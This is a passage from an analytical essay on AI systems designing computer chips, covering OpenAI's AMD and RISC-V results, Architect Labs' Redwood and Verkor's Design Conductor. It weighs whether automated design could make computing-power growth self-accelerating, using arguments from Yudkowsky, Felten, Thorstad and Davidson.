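Jalapeño was a new design, and first versions often leave room for improvement. AMD's main GPUs are a harder test because engineers have refined the same blocks for years. In a joint project with AMD, OpenAI's models rewrote the RTL code for calculation, control and data movement in several of these blocks, improving power, performance and area by up to 14%. AMD has put some of the changes into a design it recently sent to be manufactured, and others into the files for later versions. AMD also confirmed gains of less than 10% on important blocks of its next flagship CPU.

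AMD's decision to manufacture the changes is better evidence than the 14% figure. OpenAI hasn't said how the 14% is split between power, speed and area, and the figure describes the best result on individual blocks. If it were all area, and the block took up a tenth of the chip, the chip would shrink by 1.4%. No one has published measurements from finished AMD chips.

A smaller circuit in synthesis doesn't always mean a smaller chip. 雷峰网 gives the example of two adders that are never used at the same time. A model can merge them into one, but the data then has to travel further and pass through additional switches, and the extra wires and amplifiers may use up the space saved. AMD would have seen such effects before tape-out, so the changes it adopted presumably remained worthwhile despite them.

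Checking the changes is also difficult, because a block has to deliver the right value at the right tick. If a multiplier finishes a tick early, the surrounding circuit may still read the result at the old time. A model might also remove a register that seemed only to pass data along. The block then works in ordinary tests, but when the next block pauses while new data is arriving, the circuit has nowhere to hold the old data and overwrites it.

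Sequential equivalence checking can find such errors. The software starts the old and new versions from their reset states and tries to prove that they respond the same way to every permitted sequence of inputs. OpenAI's models used Synopsys's tools to check that each change preserved the block's behaviour, but OpenAI hasn't said which methods they used or how many versions they tried.

OpenAI says that the GPU project achieved about a year's worth of normal engineering progress in less than five months, at least 2.4 times the normal pace. This is the clearest claim of a shorter schedule in any of these projects. But it compares the work with an estimate of what engineers would have done, and it covers only the improvement of finished blocks. The models may also have found the easiest savings first, so a second pass over the same blocks could be slower.

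### Two small processors as a test

OpenAI also tested its models on two open-source processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex. Both use RISC-V, a free standard for the instructions a processor can execute. In one task, the models had to make the existing RTL code faster. In the other, they received only a written specification and a template for the connections, and had to design the processor.

The test covered 9,881 runs. A design scored zero if it failed the functional checks or took up more than 16 times the area of the original. Otherwise, its score depended on how many instructions it completed per clock cycle on programs the model had not seen, and on an estimate of its clock speed. GPT-6.2 Astra, with about 112,000 tokens (pieces of words) per run, had the highest average score on both processors. When it improved PicoRV32's existing code, it scored about twice as high as the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

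All five models tested did better when they started from the specification than when they revised existing code. A model that starts from the specification can choose its own pipeline instead of keeping the existing arrangement of registers and control signals. Among OpenAI's results, this is the closest to AI choosing a processor's internal organisation.

The comparison favors the new designs, however. Their designers could omit features of the originals, such as performance counters and some additional instructions. PicoRV32's author designed it to be small, not fast, so a model that may use 16 times the area can beat it more easily. The clock speeds were also estimated before layout, and long wires could lower them. The scores are a good measure of how quickly the models are improving, but not of whether they could replace the designers of a commercial processor.

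### From a written specification to a checked design

The start-up Architect Labs gave its AI system a much larger task. Two human architects wrote the specification of Redwood, an inference chip for robots, drones and other devices with limited power. The company's paper, *Redwood* (2026), reports that the system wrote the RTL code, tests, formal proofs, firmware and kernels in less than two weeks, and that people did not intervene in anything below the specification.

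Redwood runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after it leaves the factory. It can run open language models such as Qwen at 250 million clock ticks a second. According to Architect Labs, the tests covered more than 95% of the code and more than 95% of a list of situations the chip should handle, and the first version it loaded onto the FPGA had no bugs.

Running real models on hardware is much better evidence than passing the system's own tests. But an FPGA can't reveal the problems that arise in the layout of a custom chip, such as overheating or a signal that arrives late because its wire is too long. At 95% coverage, the tests also leave some code unrun, and the code they do run can still contain errors that appear only with certain data.

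Architect Labs says that Redwood would do 1.75 times as much work as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano while using about half the power. R&D World explains that the company measured the Nvidia product but calculated Redwood's performance from the FPGA version, assuming that Samsung would make the chip with an 8-nanometre process. Peddie, in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, fairly calls the project "a prototype and a projection". Redwood does only inference, while the Jetson contains a general graphics processor. Nvidia has announced a successor to the Jetson for the first half of 2027, with twice the inference performance of the current model.

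Redwood's most striking result is how few people it took. Two architects worked for two weeks, or about one person-month, whereas designing a new Nvidia GPU takes an estimated 3,000 person-years. The projects are not equally hard, and Redwood has not been through layout, manufacture or years of use by customers. The comparison also leaves out the people who built the AI system, as the old productivity figures for design reuse left out the designers of the reused blocks.

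Design Conductor, an agent from the start-up Verkor, brought a simpler chip closer to manufacture. In 12 hours it turned a 219-word specification into a RISC-V processor, including the layout file that a factory would need. The specification's length is a little misleading, since the RISC-V standard fills hundreds of pages and the designs of many processors that follow it are public. TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* adds that the agent used an academic model of a 7-nanometre process. No factory runs that process, so someone would have to redo the layout to make the chip.

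At least one chip designed by AI has been manufactured, although Luke James, a hardware journalist, writes that none exists in physical silicon. In 2023 Chinese researchers described a RISC-V processor that their program had generated in less than five hours from examples of inputs and correct outputs, without a language model. They had it manufactured with an old 65-nanometre process, and it ran the Linux operating system about as well as Intel's 486SX of 1991.

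Ricursive Intelligence, founded by AlphaChip's lead researchers Goldie and Mirhoseini, wants to automate the whole path from an AI model to the chip it runs on. The company trained its own language model to power its design platform and released a general version called Ripple-65B Preview. Its announcement, *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model*, reports a full development cost of $32 million and a score of 80.5 on a test of agentic coding, a record for American models with downloadable weights. These figures make a cheap, capable agent plausible, but the announcement contains no results for a chip.

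### When the design software becomes the slow part

Architect Labs says that after any change to Redwood's specification, its system can rewrite the design, check it again and load it onto the FPGA within 48 hours. The company excludes runs on the whole chip, whose length depends on the EDA software.

An agent therefore helps more when each simulation run is short. Suppose an engineer needs four hours to understand a failed test and fix the code, and an agent needs five minutes. On a small block that takes ten minutes to simulate, the agent cuts each round of fixing and simulating from 250 minutes to 15, which is about 17 times as fast. On a whole chip that takes 12 hours to simulate, it cuts each round from 16 hours to just over 12, which is only 1.3 times as fast.

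Agents can shorten the wait by testing many versions in parallel, if the company can pay for the servers and software licences. They can also learn to drop unpromising versions before the expensive steps. But if each change depends on the result of the previous run, the agent has to wait just as an engineer does.

The more human time AI removes from chip design, the more the pace of design depends on computing power. In the earlier example of a ten-month project, engineers work for seven months and wait for computers for three. Computers twice as fast would cut the project to 8.5 months, a compute exponent of about 0.23. If agents did the engineers' seven months of work in 0.7 months, the project would take 3.7 months, and computers twice as fast would then cut it to 2.2 months, an exponent of about 0.75. These numbers are only illustrative, and the factory adds delays after tape-out, but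 a permanent rise in this exponent could change the growth rate of computing power.

### Which results exist in silicon?

The AI systems that do the most design work with the fewest people have the fewest results in manufactured chips. In the table, "silicon" means a chip that a factory made to the design in question, which excludes FPGAs.

| System or project | Main result | In silicon by late 2026? |
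|---|---|---|
| DSO.ai and Cerebrus | Better layouts, fewer hours of engineers' work | Yes, in many commercial chips |
| PrefixRL | Smaller adders and similar circuits | Yes, in Nvidia's H100 |
| AlphaEvolve | Fewer bits in one TPU circuit | Google planned to include it in a coming TPU |
| Jalapeño | Smaller arithmetic circuits, possibly a shorter schedule | Yes, in working samples |
| OpenAI's work for AMD | Better GPU and CPU blocks in less time | AMD has sent some for manufacture |
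| OpenAI's RISC-V test | Faster small processors in simulation | No |
| Redwood | A complete design with two human architects | No, only on an FPGA |
| Design Conductor | A simple processor and its layout in 12 hours | No |
| Chinese processor of 2023 | A simple processor in under five hours | Yes, with a 65-nanometre process |

Smaller circuits are the best-supported result of using AI in chip design. They appear in chips from several companies, and individual blocks mostly shrink by about 10% to 25%. These gains are valuable to a chipmaker, but older design software produced similar ones, and a single generation of process technology used to bring larger ones.

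The evidence for shorter schedules and smaller teams is more recent. It is also much weaker, because it rests on the companies' own estimates of how long people would have taken. If these gains are real, they matter more for premise 3 than any saving in area, because the share of the work that people do has long limited the speedup from better tools.

None of the systems has yet produced a new architecture that beats the best human one in a manufactured chip. At OpenAI and Architect Labs, people decided what the chip should do and how its main parts should work together, or at least wrote the specification that determined this. The RISC-V test gave models more freedom, but only over the internal design of small processors whose instruction set people had defined long before.

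## Is AI-driven chip design different in kind or only in degree?

AI agents now write RTL code and trace failed tests, which people did until recently. Whether this differs in kind from fifty years of earlier automation depends on what "different in kind" means. Four questions make the phrase more precise, and they apply equally to old and new software.

1. Does the machine replace the designer, or does it help one?
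2. Does any step still run at human speed, meaning that it takes as long as somebody needs to think, read or hold a meeting?
3. Do the gains go back into the next round, so that each better chip gives the next one a faster, abler or larger team of designers?
4. Does the loop reach process technology and factories as well as design?

| | Logic synthesis | AlphaChip | Agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
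| Replaces the designer? | In one task | In one task, which software could already do | In most tasks below the specification, but only in demonstrations |
| Steps at human speed | Most of the rest of the design | Most of the rest of the design | At least the specification, the architecture and the review |
| Gains go back into the next round? | The program runs faster, but people have to improve it | Training runs faster, and the network learns from past chips | More agents can run, and each can run faster |
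| Reaches process technology and factories? | No | No | Not in the projects that companies have described in detail |

No tool passes on all four counts.

### Software has always replaced somebody

Intel's engineers translated the RTL code of the 80286 into gates by hand, and within a few years software was doing that job. If replacing people at a task makes a tool different in kind, chip design software met that standard in the 1980s, and the pace of Moore's law did not change.

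People who see only a difference of degree can argue that nearly every design tool has followed the same pattern. Engineers thought a task needed their judgement, programs became good enough to do it, and the engineers moved to a higher level of abstraction, from drawing transistors to choosing gates and then to writing RTL code. Companies used the time saved to design larger chips. On this view, agents will move engineers up one more level, to writing specifications, and companies will ask for more ambitious chips or a separate chip for every product.

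This pattern can continue only if the next level has enough work to keep people busy. Writing RTL code occupied large teams for decades, but specifying Redwood, the inference chip from Architect Labs, occupied two architects. The specification that Design Conductor turned into a processor was 219 words long. If a complete specification takes a few weeks, most of the engineers will have no work at that level. The pattern may still hold, because Design Conductor also relied on a long public standard, and deciding what a chip should do is hard when nobody knows which AI models it will have to run. So far, there are too few real cases to tell how long that decision takes when the rest of the design work is automated.

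Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* separates assistance from replacement in its safety rules for AI research, with one capability threshold for "acceleration" and another for "automation". The company expects the two to arrive together, but thinks either could raise some of the risks on its own. The distinction seems right for chip design too, since an assistant could double a team's output without replacing anyone, and an automatic designer could be slower than the team it replaced.

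### Using computers and running on them

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky also applies his comparison with investment to programs that improve themselves only once. A compiler, which translates source code into machine code, can optimise its own code. It then runs faster but makes no further improvements to itself, like an investor who buys a single bond and spends the interest.

Logic synthesis does better than the compiler because it runs faster on each new generation of chips. But its methods improve only when programmers invent better ones, and neither the programmers nor the engineers who use the program think any faster than they did in 1990. As Yudkowsky put it, "Intel's engineers running on computers is not like Intel's engineers using computers."

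The best reason to think AI-driven chip design is different in kind is that AI models can now help improve the chips they run on. In 2008 designers that run on chips were only a thought experiment, but by 2026 OpenAI's models had improved the circuits of Jalapeño, a chip built to run such models. If the new chip does more work per dollar, OpenAI can afford to run more copies of these models, or faster ones, and the same will be true of the next chip.

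AI-driven chip design is less of a break from earlier practice than it sounds. Choosing logic gates was skilled mental work when people did it, and computers have done it since the 1980s. They have taken over a growing share of the designer's thinking, one task at a time, and AI agents have sharply increased that share. Until it reaches 100%, the difference between designers using chips and design running on chips is one of degree.

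The size of the effect also depends on how much of the new computing power goes back into chip design. OpenAI is building Jalapeño mainly to serve its AI models to users, so most of the chip's work will presumably be unrelated to chip design. But a company can reassign computing power within days, whereas training an engineer takes years. That difference would matter a good deal to a company that put everything into designing its next chip.

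Extra computing power may also bring diminishing returns. The computer scientist Edward Felten, who wrote the Princeton CITP post on diminishing returns in chess, worked out a pessimistic case in which a machine's skill at designing machines rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence. Intelligence then grows roughly as T log T over a time T, barely faster than linearly. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) adds Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling to the tasks where exponentially more computing has brought only linear gains. He also points out that the transistor count of the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, so anyone who thinks intelligence grows in proportion must accept that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

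Davidson and colleagues note that more computing power can run more copies of the same AI system, which is like hiring more researchers, so research effort can double even if no single agent improves. Additional researchers do get in one another's way. Yudkowsky says that ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred do in a hundred years. But despite the waste in large teams, the transistor count grew exponentially, and much faster than the research effort behind it.

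Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the unit. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten concedes that chess ratings, which rise in a straight line, could be rescaled to rise exponentially, as could any steadily growing measure. He therefore asks which unit is natural, and for chess he defends the usual rating. For chips, the natural units are the number of transistors, or calculations per second or per dollar, and these grew exponentially for decades. Chess programs are also close to their ceiling, since the best already play many games without a mistake, while chips are much further from theirs.

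### Reaching the factory

Some older programs do better than the agents by the standard of the fourth question. Transistor simulators and mask-correction software have helped with process technology for decades. The agents in the best-documented projects write code for circuits, which does not make transistors smaller.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson and colleagues, distinguishes three feedback loops by how much of the work AI does. In the chip-technology loop, AI does all the mental work of research and development at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print chips. Existing factories then produce better chips, which are used to train and run more capable AI systems that continue the work on chip technology. This loop covers much more than agents do now, because it includes the thinking behind process technology, but it does not include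 building factories.

| Loop | What AI would have to take over | Delay in each round | Chance that this loop alone would accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All AI research | Months, to train a new model | About 50% |
| Chip technology | All mental work in chip research and design | Months to fit new technology into factories, and many months to make the chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | All labour of building and running chip factories | Years, to build a factory | About 80% |

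They put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for the software and chip-technology loops together, and at about 90% when chip production is included. They call these estimates, which leave out regulation and conflict, very rough. The chance is highest for chip production because that loop hardly needs new ideas. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, as long as raw materials hold out. Chip production is also the slowest loop, and the one they expect AI to take over last.

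Davidson and colleagues think a factory can start on a new chip design within weeks. Replacing the world's stock of AI chips takes far longer. Nvidia's revenue from these chips had been doubling about every 12 months, so they estimate that making as many chips as already exist takes about a year. That is fast compared with OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, which needs about two years to go from tape-out to high volume, though OpenAI was new to the chip business.

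They give three reasons to expect AI to take over chip research later than software research. Much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside companies that don't develop AI, so there is little data to train on. The tasks are more varied. And the experiments happen in the physical world, so an AI system can't quickly find out whether its idea worked. OpenAI's projects with AMD and Synopsys have since weakened the first reason, at least for design, but not the third.

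The technology writer Kevin Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem without experiments, prototypes and failures. He expects AI to speed up discovery considerably but not make it instant. His example is immortality, which would take many generations of experiments on living things. Trial wafers are quicker, but each still takes about three months. Davidson and colleagues do allow for physical experiments slowing progress. Whether they allow enough depends on how many trial wafers better thinking could make unnecessary, which nobody has measured.

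### Why has it not happened already?

Felten wrote in January 2018 that people who expect an intelligence explosion also have the problem of explaining why it has not already happened in a way that is consistent with their other claims. He promised the argument for a later post, but the next two in the series were about measuring AI performance.

Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, makes an argument of this kind about corporations such as Intel. He thinks there is no explosion because each improvement makes the next one harder. In one of his examples, every new version of an AI system manages a smaller improvement than the last, and the series ends at twice the original intelligence. There would be a takeoff only if the difficulty of creating intelligence rose in proportion to the intelligence, or very nearly so.

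Felten's challenge is hard to meet because of the word "consistently." If the feedback was weak because people were the slow part, we can't also expect large gains from agents that help engineers without replacing them. Anyone who says instead that the feedback was strong but harder problems offset it has to explain why AI should outpace the difficulty when earlier tools only kept up with it.

Felten's own work supports the idea that people were the slow part. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4* has a simple model of one task, such as recognising faces, in which people make errors at a constant rate and the AI system's error rate falls exponentially. Nobody gains by using the system while it makes more errors than people do. Once it makes fewer, the gains come quickly and then level off. Suppose people get 5% of cases wrong, and the system starts at 40% and halves its errors every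 year. It brings no benefit for the first three years. After four years it has delivered half of all the improvement it can ever bring, and after six years, seven eighths.

Felten took this as evidence against an explosion, because the gain from any one task is limited. One of his readers asked whether a sudden step was itself a kind of singularity. For the argument about chips, the model mainly shows that a long period without effect is weak evidence about what happens after the system overtakes people. The model leaves out the gains from an assistant that is worse than its user, which are real in chip design. Felten also grants that a better solution to one task may help with others.

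Researchers also disagree about how common accelerating growth is. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, Felten wrote that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that human population did, with its annual growth rate rising from 0.001% to 0.01%, then 0.1%, and then 1%. Thorstad uses population to make the opposite point, citing a famous 1960 model that extended the accelerating curve and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Both are right, since population did grow faster than exponentially but later stopped doing so. As people grew richer, they began to have fewer children, so more output no longer meant more people. The equivalent in chip design would be gains that no longer went back into the next round.

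Thorstad doubts self-improvement mainly because ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish are caught first, and replacing the fisherman with a machine does not bring them back. His leading example is the 18-fold fall in research productivity in semiconductors. He concedes that part of the fall may come from how much a researcher now has to learn, which would be less of an obstacle for an AI system.

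The same record also supports the view that AI-driven design is different in kind. Each doubling of effort still produced about five doublings of the result, so Davidson and colleagues can accept the fall in productivity and still expect acceleration. Progress can speed up despite falling productivity if each improvement in chips adds more than enough research effort to produce the next one. This could happen with AI researchers because better chips can run more of them, but it never happened with human researchers because better chips don't produce more engineers.

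Thorstad has a stronger argument about how long the growth has to last. He disputes the claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. That claim requires returns to stay high through many rounds of improvement, and he objects that the philosopher David Chalmers drew his evidence from a single moment, Alan Turing's early work on computers. The objection is good, but it also applies to the history of chip design. Fifty years of engineers using better and better tools is still one period, and it can't show what happens when only other machines use them.

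The pace of Moore's law could change substantially even without a singularity. Thorstad's paper does not rule out, for example, a lasting fall in the doubling time from two years to one.

### A parallel from software

Software doesn't have to be fabricated on wafers, so a change in kind should appear there before it appears in chips. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that its progress in AI had not sped up significantly. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), the lab's internal index of its models' capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and investment.

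A few weeks later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded much more enthusiastic. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The term here means that AI systems help scientists design, train and debug their successors.

Both statements can be true, because AI may help a lot while progress stays steady if each model is harder to improve than the last. This matches the strong reading of Moore's law. Faster releases don't settle the question either, since a lab can release the same improvement in four small steps or two large ones. The October statement is the better evidence because it is based on a measured trend, although the lab built the index itself.

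The 88% figure helps explain why AI could write most of the code yet change so little. If the other 12% of changes had once taken an average amount of people's time and now took none, while the rest took as long as ever, the staff would get about 14% more done. In practice AI must have shortened the rest too, but programming is only one part of AI research, and faster coding doesn't shorten the wait for computing power to run experiments. By the four questions, Google's AI was still mostly an assistant in late 2026.

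Full replacement would not necessarily lead to a runaway even in software. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* cites Tom Davidson's March 2025 estimate that the software loop would most likely squeeze three years of AI progress into one, and possibly ten, before other constraints slowed it down.

### When the last slow step goes

Thorstad points out that if nine tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the remaining tenth, the bottleneck, can't speed up at all, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. This explains how a series of small differences in degree can end in a difference in kind.

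The ten-month chip project described earlier includes 210 days of people's work and 90 days of waiting for computers. The table shows how long the design would take as agents remove people's work and computers get faster, if the chip becomes no more complicated.

| People's work left | Today's computers | Computers 10 times as fast | Computers 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 300 days | 219 days | 210 days |
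| 21 days | 111 days | 30 days | 21 days |
| 2 days | 92 days | 11 days | 2 days |
| None | 90 days | 9 days | 2 hours |

Removing the last human work from chip design makes a difference in kind, though the step looks trivial at the time. With today's computers, removing the last two days of human work shortens the project from 92 days to 90. With computers a thousand times as fast, it shortens the project from about two days to two hours. As long as any human work remains, faster computers help less and less, and the compute exponent β falls towards zero. When none remains, β stays at 1, which is above the difficulty exponent θ in every fit to the record that the growth models allow.

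The effect would also take a while to show. At one doubling every two years, computers take 20 years to become a thousand times as fast, although a company can get some of the benefit at once by renting more of them. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing how much an extra 1% of AI workers adds to the pace of progress with how much an extra 1% of people adds. They say the transition starts when the AI figure passes a tenth of the human one and ends when it passes nine tenths. They think this could take anywhere from months to decades.

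Companies may decide to keep having an engineer review the design before tape-out, even if the engineer seldom finds anything, because a mistake that reaches the factory means a new set of masks and months of delay. Governments might also require such a review. Tyler expected these checks to become rarer as confidence in the machines grew, and competition would also discourage them. But a two-day review would add little time while the rest of the design takes three months, and would seem too slow only if the rest took two hours.

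The factory is a harder obstacle because no one can choose to skip it. Jalapeño's first chips arrived about 180 days after tape-out. With that wait added to the last column of the table, a project with two days of human work takes 182 days and one with none takes just over 180, so removing people from the design makes almost no difference, however fast the computers are. The loop could change in kind only if masks, wafers and tests sped up along with the design, or if the gains came from something that needs no new chip, such as OpenAI's AI-written kernels, which ran on existing chips. But improvements of that sort belong to the software loop and add no transistors.
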